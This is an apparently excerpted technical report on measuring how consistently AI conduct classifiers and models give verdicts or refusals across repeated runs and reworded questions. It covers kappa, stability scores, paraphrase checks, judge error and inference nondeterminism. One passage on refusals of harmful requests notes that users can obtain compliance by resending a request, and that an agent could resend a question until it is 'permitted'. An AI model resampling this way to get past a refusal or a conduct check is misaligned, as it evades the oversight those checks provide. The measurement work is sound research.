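Studies use different names for these measures, so it helps to read their definitions. Faghih and colleagues report a "non-determinism rate", the share of paraphrase sets that produce at least two different labels, which is a flip rate across wordings. What they call the "flip rate" is the probability that the majority answer across paraphrases is wrong when the answer to the original wording was right, together with the reverse. Their "mismatch rate" is how often the answer to the original wording differs from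 the majority answer.

### Which verdicts change places

None of these figures records what the classifier changed to. A three-by-three table does. Suppose a tester puts 100 questions to the classifier twice and gets these counts:

| First run | Second run: permitted | Second run: no ruling | Second run: forbidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| No ruling | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
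| Forbidden | 1 | 1 | 33 | 35 |
| Total | 60 | 5 | 35 | 100 |

The verdict stayed the same for the 92 questions on the diagonal. Six questions moved into or out of "no ruling", and two reversed between "permitted" and "forbidden". A tester can build the same table for an original wording and its paraphrase, though the row and column totals will then often differ. If twice as many questions leave "no ruling" as enter it, the paraphrase has shifted verdicts in one direction, which random variation would not normally do in a large sample.

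The classifier was consistent across the two runs in whether it abstained on 94 of the 100 questions, but on 92 of those it gave a ruling both times. Each run had five abstentions, and only two were on the same questions, so an abstention in the first run recurred in the second 40% of the time.

Cohen's kappa is a standard way to correct for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$
\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}
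$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the two runs had the same overall rates but were otherwise unrelated. Both runs would then abstain on 0.05 × 0.05 of the questions and both would rule on 0.95 × 0.95, so *p*ₑ is 0.905. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The tester has to merge "permitted" and "forbidden" before doing this calculation. Kappa for all three verdicts in the same table is about 0.84, because the 90 unchanged rulings far outnumber the few abstentions. A paper that reported only this figure could describe its classifier as highly consistent even though most of its abstentions did not recur on the second run.

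Larsen had two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 replies. They agreed on 89.1% of them, but kappa was only 0.62 because the great majority of replies were plain refusals. They agreed least on the middle category, partial answers. Llama chose that label for only 47% of the replies that Claude gave it to, and about three quarters of all their disagreements involved it. Partial answers differ from abstentions, but both fall between two clearer labels.

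Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two sets of answers. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) applied it to five paraphrases of each moral dilemma. The study also found that at least four of the five paraphrases got the same answer on 75.9% of dilemmas. That figure also needs a baseline, because a model that chose between two options by tossing a fair coin would give at least four matching answers 37.5% of the time.

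Five abstentions are too few to learn much from. When 2 of 5 abstentions recur, the 95% confidence interval for the recurrence rate runs from about 12% to 77%. A stability test therefore needs many questions that call for "no ruling", even if agents seldom ask such questions in practice.

Questions that share a scenario should not count as independent evidence. A test set might contain 30 questions about suppliers accused of wrongdoing, and the classifier could get them all wrong for the same reason. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which tested model decisions on 262 prompts, sorts the prompts into 34 families and resamples whole families to calculate its intervals. This usually makes the intervals wider, but they better reflect how far the findings would extend to a new scenario.

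### Measuring the effect of wording

Pairs of answers to different wordings disagree partly because of the wording and partly by chance. Libert and colleagues subtract the part due to chance. Suppose a question has *K* wordings with *n* draws on each. Let *p̂*ₖ be the share of draws on wording *k* that return "no ruling", and *p̄* the average of these shares. The observed variance between wordings is

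$$
s^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat p_k - \bar p)^2
$$

This would be above zero even if wording had no effect, since a limited number of draws rarely gives exactly the same share twice. If every wording had the same true rate, the expected variance from sampling alone would be *p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*. Libert and colleagues subtract this amount and set any negative result to zero:

$$
\sigma^2_{\text{between}} = \max\left(0,\; s^2 - \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}\right)
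$$

They then compare the result with the largest value that *s*² can take. This occurs when the classifier always abstains on about half of the wordings and never on the rest. With five wordings the most even split is three to two, which gives a maximum, *v*ₘₐₓ, of 0.30. The stability score is

$$
S = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{v_{\max}}}
$$

A score of 1 means wording has no detectable effect on how often the classifier abstains, and 0 means it has the largest possible effect. The square root turns the variance into something like a standard deviation, on the same scale as the rates.

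Suppose a tester takes 100 draws on each of five wordings of the supplier question, and the abstention rates are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, and their squared distances from it add up to 0.5. Dividing by 4 gives an *s*² of 0.125. Subtracting the sampling variance of 0.25/100, or 0.0025, leaves 0.1225. Dividing that by 0.30 gives 0.408, whose square root is 0.639, so *S* is about 0.36.

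Pairwise disagreement describes the same data in a way that an agent's owner might find easier to use. Averaging 2*p*(1 − *p*) over the five wordings gives 0.30, so two draws on the same wording disagree 30% of the time about whether there is a ruling. For two different wordings with rates *p* and *q*, the probability of disagreement is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). This averages 0.55 over all ten pairs, so changing the wording adds 25 percentage points. The gap is always twice *s*², so before the correction for noise the two approaches give the same information about wording.

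The correction matters most when there are few draws. If all five wordings have a true rate of 0.5 and the tester takes only five draws on each, chance alone would give an *s*² of about 0.05. Without the correction, *S* would then be roughly 0.6, which looks like a substantial wording effect. The correction assumes equal rates, so it subtracts a little too much when the rates differ. With 100 draws the error is negligible. With five draws on each wording in the supplier example, *S* would come out at around 0.40 instead of 0.36.

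*S* only measures the effect of wording. If all five rates are 0.5, it is about 1, the best possible score, although any two draws disagree half the time. Libert and colleagues cover this with a separate decisiveness score, *D*, which for a single question is

$$
D = 1 - 4\bar p(1-\bar p)
$$

*D* is 0 when the average abstention rate is 0.5 and 1 when the classifier always or never abstains, so it identifies the case that *S* does not. But because *D* uses the average over wordings, it can be low even when the answers to each wording are completely predictable. For example, a classifier that always abstains on three wordings and never on the other two has a *D* of only 0.04. Reporting disagreement on the same wording alongside disagreement on different wordings avoids this ambiguity. The two figures would be 0% and 60% for that classifier, but both would be 50% for the coin-tossing classifier.

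The same calculation can measure the effect of context. The tester measures how often draws with the same wording but different contexts disagree, then subtracts how often draws with the same wording and the same context disagree. For example, rotating the answer options might add 15 points of disagreement, while rewording the question might add 25.

With three verdicts, *S* still treats every answer as one of two outcomes, so it cannot distinguish a wording whose answers split evenly between "no ruling" and "permitted" from one whose answers split evenly between "no ruling" and "forbidden". Calculating *S* separately for each verdict would reveal the difference. Libert and colleagues also average the variance over the five levels of a scenario before taking the square root, and averaging over questions in the same way could hide a serious problem. If one question in ten has the rates in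 the supplier example and the other nine never vary, *S* for the set is about 0.80.

*RoParQ* (2025) instead calculates the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across paraphrases of each question, averages these deviations, and reports the negative base-2 logarithm of the average. An average of 0.25 scores 2 and an average of 0.125 scores 3, so each extra point means half the variation. This works poorly for a conduct classifier. If the right verdict is "no ruling" and the classifier answers "permitted" to one paraphrase and "forbidden" to another, it is wrong both times, so its accuracy doesn't vary and it counts as perfectly consistent. Faghih and colleagues label answers to factual questions "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". This gives abstention its own category, but two contradictory wrong answers would still share a label.

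To check that the verdict changes when the facts change, a tester could go beyond single near-variants and use a series of cases with increasingly strong evidence against the supplier: one anonymous post, many posts, a newspaper investigation, a charge, a conviction. Under the retailer's rules, the abstention rate should stay high and then drop, without going back up. Libert and colleagues' monotonicity score for such sequences divides the net change from the first level to the last by the total movement along the way, with an adjustment for noise. If the abstention rates were 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.10, the net change would be 0.85 and the total movement 1.25, giving a score of 0.68 before the adjustment. The score is below 1 because the rate rises from 0.60 at the newspaper investigation to 0.80 at the charge.

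### Checking that paraphrases keep the meaning

All of these calculations assume that the paraphrases preserve the question's meaning. If 5% of them change a material fact, about 23% of questions with five paraphrases will have at least one that does, and when the classifier correctly changes its decision in response, the calculations will count that as instability. Most researchers now have a language model write the paraphrases, which makes it easy to produce many of these errors.

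A paraphrasing model can turn a question into a statement that asserts an answer. *VWEN* (2026), a study of small models that paraphrase Vietnamese, found that some of them did this to 16–26% of questions, and at least one such output passed the automatic check on meaning. In a conduct test, this would turn "May I drop the supplier?" into "You may drop the supplier", which could bias the classifier toward that verdict. The problem almost disappeared in models whose training data included paraphrased questions.

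Faghih and colleagues filtered their paraphrases in several steps. They discarded those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, since these barely test anything. A language model then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information as the original, and a second program tested whether the two questions logically implied each other. Finally, people checked about 1,250 pairs, with 92–98% agreement. The same model wrote and judged the paraphrases, which might have biased it toward accepting them, but a stricter check with several judges did not change the conclusions.

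People who check paraphrases need precise instructions. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), at least three graduate students judged each of 500 pairs, and they could accept a paraphrase only if it did not add, remove or change key entities, relations, conditions or the intent of the question. For questions about conduct, the conditions matter most. A similarity measure could easily miss a change from an accusation to a fact. Whether that change matters depends on the rules, so the checker should see the rules as well as both wordings. The students saw only the questions, not any model's answers. This is sensible here too, because a checker who knows that a paraphrase changed the verdict may start looking for a reason to excuse the change.

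*When Protection Overrides Consequences* applied the same principle to model-written rewordings. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts once each, and the researchers discarded any rewrite that either of two judges rejected on any criterion, which left 262 prompts. They did not repair rejected rewrites or choose among rewrites according to how the tested models answered. The prompts that are hardest to paraphrase may also be the ones on which models are least steady, so a careful study would report which kinds of question it discarded.

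A tester can specify exactly what a model should change in a question, instead of letting it reword the question freely. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave two models rules for five types of rewording: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive, a more formal style, and African American English. Human annotators checked 4,452 of the results for meaning, naturalness and whether they followed the rule. The annotators agreed well on prepositions (kappa 0.76 to 0.92) but poorly on synonyms (0.16 to 0.23). Automatic filters worked poorly for the switch between active and passive, where annotators accepted only 43% of the sentences that had passed the filter.

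Such rules prevent effects in opposite directions from cancelling out. On a test of social bias, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell by only 0.1% on average across all five types of rewording, but it rose by 1.9% with formal wording and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. These effects on accuracy are small, and Chataigner and colleagues did not examine how often individual answers flipped. When no rewording passed the filters, they kept the original sentence, so some of their "paraphrases" were identical to the original. Other studies should avoid this because it would make any model look steadier than it is.

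A tester can also write fixed templates. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* used four: synonyms, antonyms, phrases that seek agreement, and stronger versions of those phrases. Many models answered "Yes" more often when the question sought agreement, and models had particular trouble with antonyms. In a conduct question, "Surely I may drop the supplier?" counts as a paraphrase because it leaves the facts unchanged, but it presses the model to agree, so the tester should report it separately from neutral rewordings. "Is it forbidden to drop the supplier?" reverses the meaning of "yes", which is a good reason to have the classifier state the verdict itself rather than just "yes" or "no".

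Paraphrases made from templates are easy to check and repeat, but they may not resemble the messages that agents send. Paraphrases that a model writes freely are more varied but harder to control, and they may share a distinctive style. If an operator has a log of real queries, the best paraphrases are probably the queries in it from different agents asking about the same thing.

A paraphrase can also omit something that nobody had recognized as part of the question. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied whether models give up an answer when a user pushes back, using five wordings for each type of pushback. Models abandoned their answer without giving another in 0.9% of cases with one wording, but in 25–30% with three of the others. Those three had dropped an explicit request to reconsider, so the models responded to the pushback itself.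 For example, when a user claimed that friends disagreed, some models replied that they had no friends. The researchers kept the wordings, which they had committed to in advance, but regraded these replies to distinguish disputing a premise from withdrawing an answer.

### Errors by the judge

Besides the problem with the wordings, the first round of grading in that study also put two quite different replies under one label. A judge can also label the same reply inconsistently, which can be measured by giving it the same text twice. Larsen did this by selecting prompts for which a model had produced five identical replies at temperature zero. The Claude judge gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Since the replies were identical, all ten flips came from the judge. The judge ran at its default temperature, which probably contributed.

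Qwen's rate is 5.8% and Llama's is 0.2%, so a judge that is reliable on one model's replies may be much less reliable on another's. Perhaps Qwen writes more replies that fall between two categories. A tester who compares two classifiers should measure the judge's noise on each, because otherwise the one with vaguer prose may look less stable than it is.

Flip rates are especially sensitive to judge error. If a judge mislabels 2% of replies at random, a classifier that never changes its verdict will appear to flip on 33% of questions over 20 draws (1 − 0.98²⁰), while pairwise disagreement would rise only to about 4%. Comparing a judge's labels on identical replies can reveal only whether it contradicts itself. If it consistently mistakes "I would lean towards allowing it" for an abstention, human labels are needed to find the error.

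Counting only the replies on which two judges agree removes genuine instability as well as judge error, because judges tend to disagree about borderline replies, and a model with unstable abstention produces more of those. When Larsen applied this filter, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, but he warns against attributing the whole drop to judge error.

### Rewordings that break the answer format

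A fixed list of three verdicts avoids these errors only if the classifier keeps to it. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested this on five small models at temperature zero, using PARACONSIST, a set of 150 queries with five rewordings each. When the original prompt asked for a bare label or a single choice, the models often answered the reworded versions in conversational prose. About 22% of the replies to these reworded prompts contained the correct label as a whole word, and about 78% fell outside the set of permitted answers. Task type predicted the problem better than model choice did.

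Software that looks for an exact label would score all of those replies as wrong or missing, whatever the model had concluded. The problem can be worse for a conduct classifier, because a cautious developer may have programmed the agent to treat any unreadable reply as "no ruling". If 5% of replies to the original wording are unreadable and 20% of replies to the paraphrase are, the abstention rate will seem to rise by up to 15 points even if the classifier abstains no more often. Software can also miss abstentions. A program that takes the first verdict word it finds will record "It isn't forbidden, but I can't say whether it is permitted" as "forbidden".

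Liu and Meng's consistency score combines answer agreement, similarity in meaning, and stability of length. The last two help detect replies that lapse into prose, but reply length doesn't affect an agent that needs a verdict. Two replies can also have nearly identical wording but give opposite verdicts because only one contains "not". For abstention, it makes more sense to report verdict agreement and format compliance separately.

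In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury tested eight small open models. The models had to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and reply in JSON, a format that programs can read. They wrote the instructions in four ways and ran each version three times. They also extracted labels from malformed replies wherever the label was clear. After one rewording, Qwen2.5-7B chose the same category for 94% of the items, but both replies contained readable JSON for only 31%. A program that accepted only readable JSON would have discarded more than two thirds of the comparisons, although the model's decisions had hardly changed.

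Their repeated runs show that chance was not the cause. When Qwen got the original instructions three times, its success or failure at producing JSON was the same in all three runs for 98% of the items. For Olmo-3-7B, the repeated runs show that much of the disagreement would have occurred without changing the instructions. It kept the same category across three runs of the original instructions for only 34% of items, compared with 20–35% when the instructions changed. Without the repeated runs, the 20–35% would look like extreme sensitivity to wording.

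These experiments reworded the instructions, while a study of conduct questions would mostly reword the question. The simplest way to keep the two apart is to fix the operator's instructions and the list of verdicts, and change only the description of the conduct. Rewording the instructions is still worth testing, but as a change of context. *RoParQ* has models put their final answer after a set phrase, which makes the answer easy to find even in a long reply.

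Some replies will remain unreadable, and the tester should decide in advance how to handle them. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used software that applied a simpler rule to the raw text when a reply did not fit its format, and dropped replies that had merely copied a placeholder from the prompt. Only 91 of 27,280 combinations of model, prompt and format could not be recovered, but 56 of those came from a single format. A low overall failure rate can hide a high one in a particular cell. A test of abstention should therefore report "unreadable" as a fourth outcome, with a separate count for each wording, so that anyone can recalculate the results with those replies left out or counted as "no ruling".

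## Experiments that repeat the identical question

A classifier can give different verdicts when a tester sends it the identical supplier question 20 times. The rate of disagreement is the baseline for any test of wording or context.

### Why identical input gives different answers

Before a model writes each piece of text, it gives every candidate a score. At temperature *T*, the software turns the score *z*ᵢ of candidate *i* into a probability:

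$$
P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}
$$

Suppose a classifier replies with only a verdict, and "no ruling" scores 2, "permitted" scores 1 and "forbidden" scores far lower. The classifier answers "no ruling" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 97% of the time at 0.3. At exactly 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the candidate with the highest score instead. If the classifier writes out its reasoning first, sampling also adds randomness at every word of the reasoning.

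Temperature 0 should give the same answer every time, but it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the fullest explanation. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer can calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

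Thinking Machines Lab argues that the order varies mainly because of changes in the batch, the group of requests from different users that a server processes together. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software divides up its sums differently for different sizes. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because the parallel units of a graphics processor finish at unpredictable moments, but when a processor repeated the same multiplication of two large tables of numbers 1,000 times, the results matched to the last bit. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of batch size with a simple example. To add four numbers for a single request, the processor may split the work between two units and compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four requests in the batch, each unit has enough to do, so one unit adds all four numbers in sequence for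 each request. The verdict on the supplier question could thus depend on how many other agents are querying the server in the same second.

Such differences usually affect only the last digits of a score. They matter when the two highest scores are nearly equal, because, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, a tiny change can then alter which candidate ranks first. Each word the model generates becomes part of its input, so one changed word can change the rest of the reply. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found this especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a rounding difference near the start can lead to a different chain of thought. If rounding had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing any given word, a 500-word reply would diverge in about 39% of runs, compared with 0.1% for a one-word verdict. At temperature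 0, a classifier that gives only a verdict should therefore be more consistent than one that reasons first, though the reasoning may well improve its verdicts.

Besides batching, answers can vary because servers often store their work on the opening part of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines how this reuse changes the arithmetic even when the server handles a request alone. A conduct classifier would be well suited to such storage, since every query would probably begin with the same long set of rules.

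Engineers can remove most of this variation, but doing so slows the server. Thinking Machines Lab proposes adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Zhao and colleagues found that this approach can cut the number of requests a server handles by up to 74%. Their own system processes each new prompt by itself, then pads every batch to one fixed size while the model generates its replies. In one comparison, a single generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 88.4 with the fixed order of addition and 32.6 with their system. Their system guarantees repeatable output only while the hardware, software and number format stay the same. *Vosti* (2026) adds that fixed arithmetic achieves little if the parts of the server that schedule and store requests can still give it different input.

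SGLang, an open-source program for running models, has a deterministic mode, but the operator must switch it on. A retailer that rents a classifier from another company would depend on that company to do so.

### Agents that should stop before acting

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether agents recognise when they should not carry out a task. It uses 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair but abstain from the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or a conflict between records. In one pair, a user wants a briefing based on a draft law approved in 2024, but in the version where the agent should abstain, the official registry lists the approved draft as 2025. The simulated tools always return the same output for the same input, so differences between runs come from the agent.

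Liu and colleagues ran each task once for most of the 17 models. They ran the whole set three times for GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's default sampling settings, and for Kimi K2.5, at temperature 0. A task counts as a flip if the agent passed it in some runs and failed it in others.

| Result over three runs | GPT-5.5, should act | GPT-5.5, should abstain | Kimi K2.5, should act | Kimi K2.5, should abstain |
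|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 9.6% | 16.2% | 23.2% | 37.3% |
| Tasks passed every time | 211 | 142 | 133 | 93 |
| Tasks passed twice | 14 | 23 | 35 | 50 |
| Tasks passed once | 11 | 18 | 26 | 46 |
| Tasks never passed | 22 | 70 | 66 | 69 |

Overall scores changed little across the three runs. GPT-5.5 handled both versions correctly in 52.6%, 53.5% and 55.1% of pairs, and Kimi K2.5 did so in 33.5%, 34.0% and 36.8%. About a fifth of GPT-5.5's pairs and a third of Kimi's changed outcome between runs, but most of these changes cancelled out, so the overall scores don't show the instability.

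The counts in the table imply that when GPT-5.5 abstained correctly in one run, it did so again in another run about 92% of the time. For Kimi K2.5 the figure was about 77%.

Kimi flipped more than twice as often as GPT-5.5, even though it ran at temperature 0. The models differ in many other ways, so temperature may still have an effect, but setting it to 0 does not guarantee a stable outcome. Gemini 3 Flash was much steadier. Over two runs at temperature 0, its outcome changed on 2.4% of the tasks where it should act and 8.0% of those where it should abstain. These figures look lower partly because there were only two runs, and the equivalent two-run figures for abstention are about 11% for GPT-5.5 and 25% for Kimi.

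GPT-5.5's extra flips on tasks where it should abstain seem to reflect the difficulty of those tasks rather than show that abstaining is inherently less stable than acting. It passed about 87% of the tasks where it should act and only about 65% of those where it should abstain, and a pass rate closer to one half leaves more room for outcomes to differ. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this, is 0.72 for acting and 0.76 for abstaining when calculated from the table. Kimi's values are 0.66 and 0.50, so its abstentions do look less steady even after the correction. With either model, an agent's owner still experiences the uncorrected flip rate.

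Changes between pass and fail do not exactly match changes in the agent's decision to act or abstain. If a task involves an irreversible step, such as sending an email or deleting a file, the agent passes the abstention version only if it withholds that step and also says that it is stopping or asks for clarification. A language model judges what the agent said. If a purchasing agent leaves a supplier in place in two runs but explains why in only one, it passes that run and fails the other, although it took the same action in both. If it drops the supplier in one run and halts without explanation in the next, it fails both, and the task counts as stable.

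This probably affects Kimi most. In 37.6% of its abstention runs in the main experiment, it withheld the action without saying that it was abstaining, compared with 14.2% for GPT-5.5. Some of Kimi's flips may therefore be changes in what it wrote rather than what it did. In the other member of each pair, an agent can fail by mishandling the tools, which is unrelated to abstention.

An agent also makes a series of decisions before it stops, and each can change the course of the run. A conduct classifier answers a single question, so it would probably change its answer less often on problems of similar difficulty. Still, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.5 are far more capable than the models in most repetition studies, and neither abstained consistently.

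### Refusals of harmful requests

Larsen repeated each prompt at several temperatures, which makes the effect of sampling easier to see. He gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds, for 20 replies per request and 70,080 in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge. Over all 20 replies, the label changed on 18.4% of requests for Gemma 3 12B, 26.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 27.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 27.7% for Qwen 3 8B. With the temperature held fixed and only the seed changing, the flip rates were lower:

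| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the average flip rate from 19.4% to 7.8%. Much of the reduction came between 0.3 and 0, and Qwen 3 8B was about as unstable at 0.3 as at 1.

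Some of the remaining flips at temperature 0 came from the judge. In at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips, the judge gave different labels to five identical replies. It probably caused more of the flips than that. The judge gave mixed labels to 5.8% of the requests for which Qwen 2.5 wrote five identical replies, and if it was equally noisy on the rest, its errors could account for well over half of the 9.2% in the table. The same check found almost no noise for Llama 3.1 8B, so most of that model's 5.1% must have come from the model itself. Larsen could not run the check on the other two models, so nobody knows how much of Qwen 3's 12.0% came from the model rather than the judge.

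The instability was heavily concentrated in requests involving copyright. Larsen sorted the requests into categories by keyword and calculated the majority share for each, using the same 80% threshold for instability.

| Category | Requests | Average majority share | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 57% | 89% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 82% | 20% |
| Hacking | 118 | 86% | 22% |
| Self-harm | 15 | 99% | 0% |

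Larsen suggests that the models are unsure whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm, whereas their training gives clear guidance on self-harm. This fits the idea that verdicts vary where a rule is unclear. Another possible reason is that a model that tries to comply may recall only part of the text, which the judge could label a partial answer.

The choice of questions greatly affects the flip rate. These models would have looked almost perfectly stable on a test of only self-harm requests and very unstable on one of only copyright requests. The range of 18% to 28% applies to this particular mixture, most of which the models refused consistently. A conduct classifier that agents consult mainly when they are in doubt would receive a much larger share of borderline questions.

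Larsen also found that requests with higher compliance rates had a lower majority share, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. He takes this as a sign that models respond less consistently to borderline requests. But some of this correlation is expected when models refuse nearly every request, because a request they sometimes comply with will almost always have mixed labels.

When labels are mixed like this, a user can get compliance by repeating a request. In 454 combinations of model and request, about 13% of the total, at least one of the 20 replies complied in full. Among these combinations, the median expected number of tries needed to get full compliance was only two. Similarly, an agent asking whether an action is allowed could resend the question after "no ruling" until it gets "permitted".

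All four models are small, and Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, found that larger models answer much more consistently. They asked six general-purpose models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and called an answer consistent if it appeared at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were consistent on 53% to 79% of questions, and three models with 50 to 80 billion parameters were consistent on 96% to 99%. At a temperature of 1, the smaller models were consistent on 11% to 50% of questions and the larger ones on 87% to 98%.

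The larger models may have seen some of the questions in training, which would make their answers steadier through memorization. The questions also had established answers and no option to abstain. As with the agents, the totals varied much less than the individual answers. At a temperature of 1, Llama 3 8B Instruct was consistent on only half of the questions, yet the standard deviation of its accuracy over ten runs was 0.3 percentage points.

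### Legal questions that divided judges

Larger models' answers are much less consistent when a question has no settled answer. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one of the three judges had dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. Three models then chose which party should win, answering each question 20 times at temperature 0, with the other settings chosen to minimize randomness.

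| Model | Questions with mixed answers | Answers that matched the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also gave 50 of the questions to o1, which runs only at a temperature of 1. It gave mixed answers on 14 of them, or 28%, with a margin of error of 12 points. All four models date from 2024 and companies have since released several generations of replacements, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. Drawing twenty answers per question makes the flip rate look severe, because GPT-4o and Gemini both had many questions on which only one or two answers differed from the rest.

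A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions. The analysis was sound in both answers, but they gave different weight to the same arguments. In a case about commercial speech, for example, answers from the same model differed on whether a restriction went further than necessary, a standard on which lawyers also disagree.

Every question had divided a panel of judges, but there was surprisingly little overlap in which ones the models wavered on. All three gave mixed answers on 24 questions, compared with the 11 or 12 expected by chance. The correlation between any two models' stability was below 0.2, so one model's wavering on a question is a poor guide to whether another will waver, and does not reliably identify the question as contested.

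Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results are more worrying for anyone who relies on consistent answers. It gave the same answer all 20 times on nearly 90% of questions, but agreed with the court only slightly more often than chance. Agreement with the court is a rough standard here, since a judge had dissented. Even so, a user who took 20 identical answers as a sign that the law was clear would be badly misled.

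The models could not abstain. For a conduct classifier, "no ruling" would often be the best response to questions like these. Adding that option might make the verdicts more consistent, since models that can answer "unknown" often repeat that answer when asked again. Or it might only move the inconsistency to the boundary between "no ruling" and one of the rulings, as in the toy model with two boundaries. Repeating the experiment with "no ruling" as a third option would be an easy way to find out.

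### How much repetition can establish

A few identical answers to one question are very weak evidence of stability. A classifier with an abstention propensity of only 0.37 would still answer "no ruling" three times in a row about 5% of the time. Twenty consecutive abstentions rule out propensities below about 0.86 with 95% confidence. Showing that the propensity is at least 0.995, roughly what a group of ten observers needs, would take about 600 consecutive abstentions. Testers can seldom run that many draws for every question, so it makes sense to reserve them for the most important ones.

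The timing of the draws also affects how often the answers agree. If a tester sends all 20 within a minute on a quiet night, the server may process them in batches of similar size, and the answers will then agree more than those that agents get over a working week. Spreading the draws over busy and quiet hours should give a more realistic figure, though it applies only until the provider changes its hardware or updates the model.

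When the answers vary, the operator learns that the question is close to a boundary or that the classifier is erratic, and can send the question to a person or take a vote over many repeated answers. Consistent mistakes are harder to catch. Among the tasks where it should have abstained, GPT-5.5 gave mixed results on 41 and failed 70 in all three runs, so a tester who looked only for varying answers would have missed those 70.

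If a model were served deterministically, repeating a question would not reveal whether it was borderline. The model would give the same answer every time, even if "no ruling" and "permitted" had almost equal scores. The tester would have to raise the temperature or reword the question to find out how close the scores were.

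## Experiments that reword moral, opinion and factual questions

Different agents rarely phrase the same question the same way, so a classifier that is consistent on one wording may still give them different verdicts. *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) reports the rewording experiment that most closely resembles a three-way verdict on conduct.

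### "Yes", "No" or "Neither"

Five models answered 200 opinion questions about technology, public policy, work culture and education. Each question had an original wording and five paraphrases, and the models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither" at temperature 0. On average, about 91% of DeepSeek Reasoner's answers to a question's paraphrases matched the model's most common answer to that question. The figure was almost the same for Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and lower for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

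With five paraphrases per question, an average of 90% means one stray answer for every two questions. The share of questions that received more than one distinct answer could therefore be anywhere from about 17%, if the stray answers were concentrated in as few questions as possible, to half, if they were spread across as many as possible.

Alhetelah and Ahmad do not report how often any model answered "Neither", or how often models switched to or from that answer when a question was reworded. A model could score 90% without ever answering "Neither". They also called the model a "strict yes-or-no answerer" in their instructions, which probably made "Neither" less likely.

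The other figures are only indirect evidence about abstention. Cohen's kappa between answers to the originals and to the paraphrases was 0.64 to 0.67 for Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, but only 0.31 for Llama and GPT-3.5. A kappa that low with high raw agreement suggests that a model gives the same answer to nearly every prompt. If raw agreement was 85%, for example, one answer would have made up about 88% of all answers. Claude agreed with each of the other models on only 33% to 48% of prompts. It may have often answered "Neither", which would mean it abstained fairly consistently, or it may have answered "No" where the others answered "Yes".

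A model can also avoid taking a side by choosing the neutral midpoint of a scale. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked four small models to rate their agreement with 239 policy statements from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. They sampled 30 answers per wording and counted a model as having a clear leaning only if the confidence interval for its average answer lay wholly outside a narrow band around neutral.

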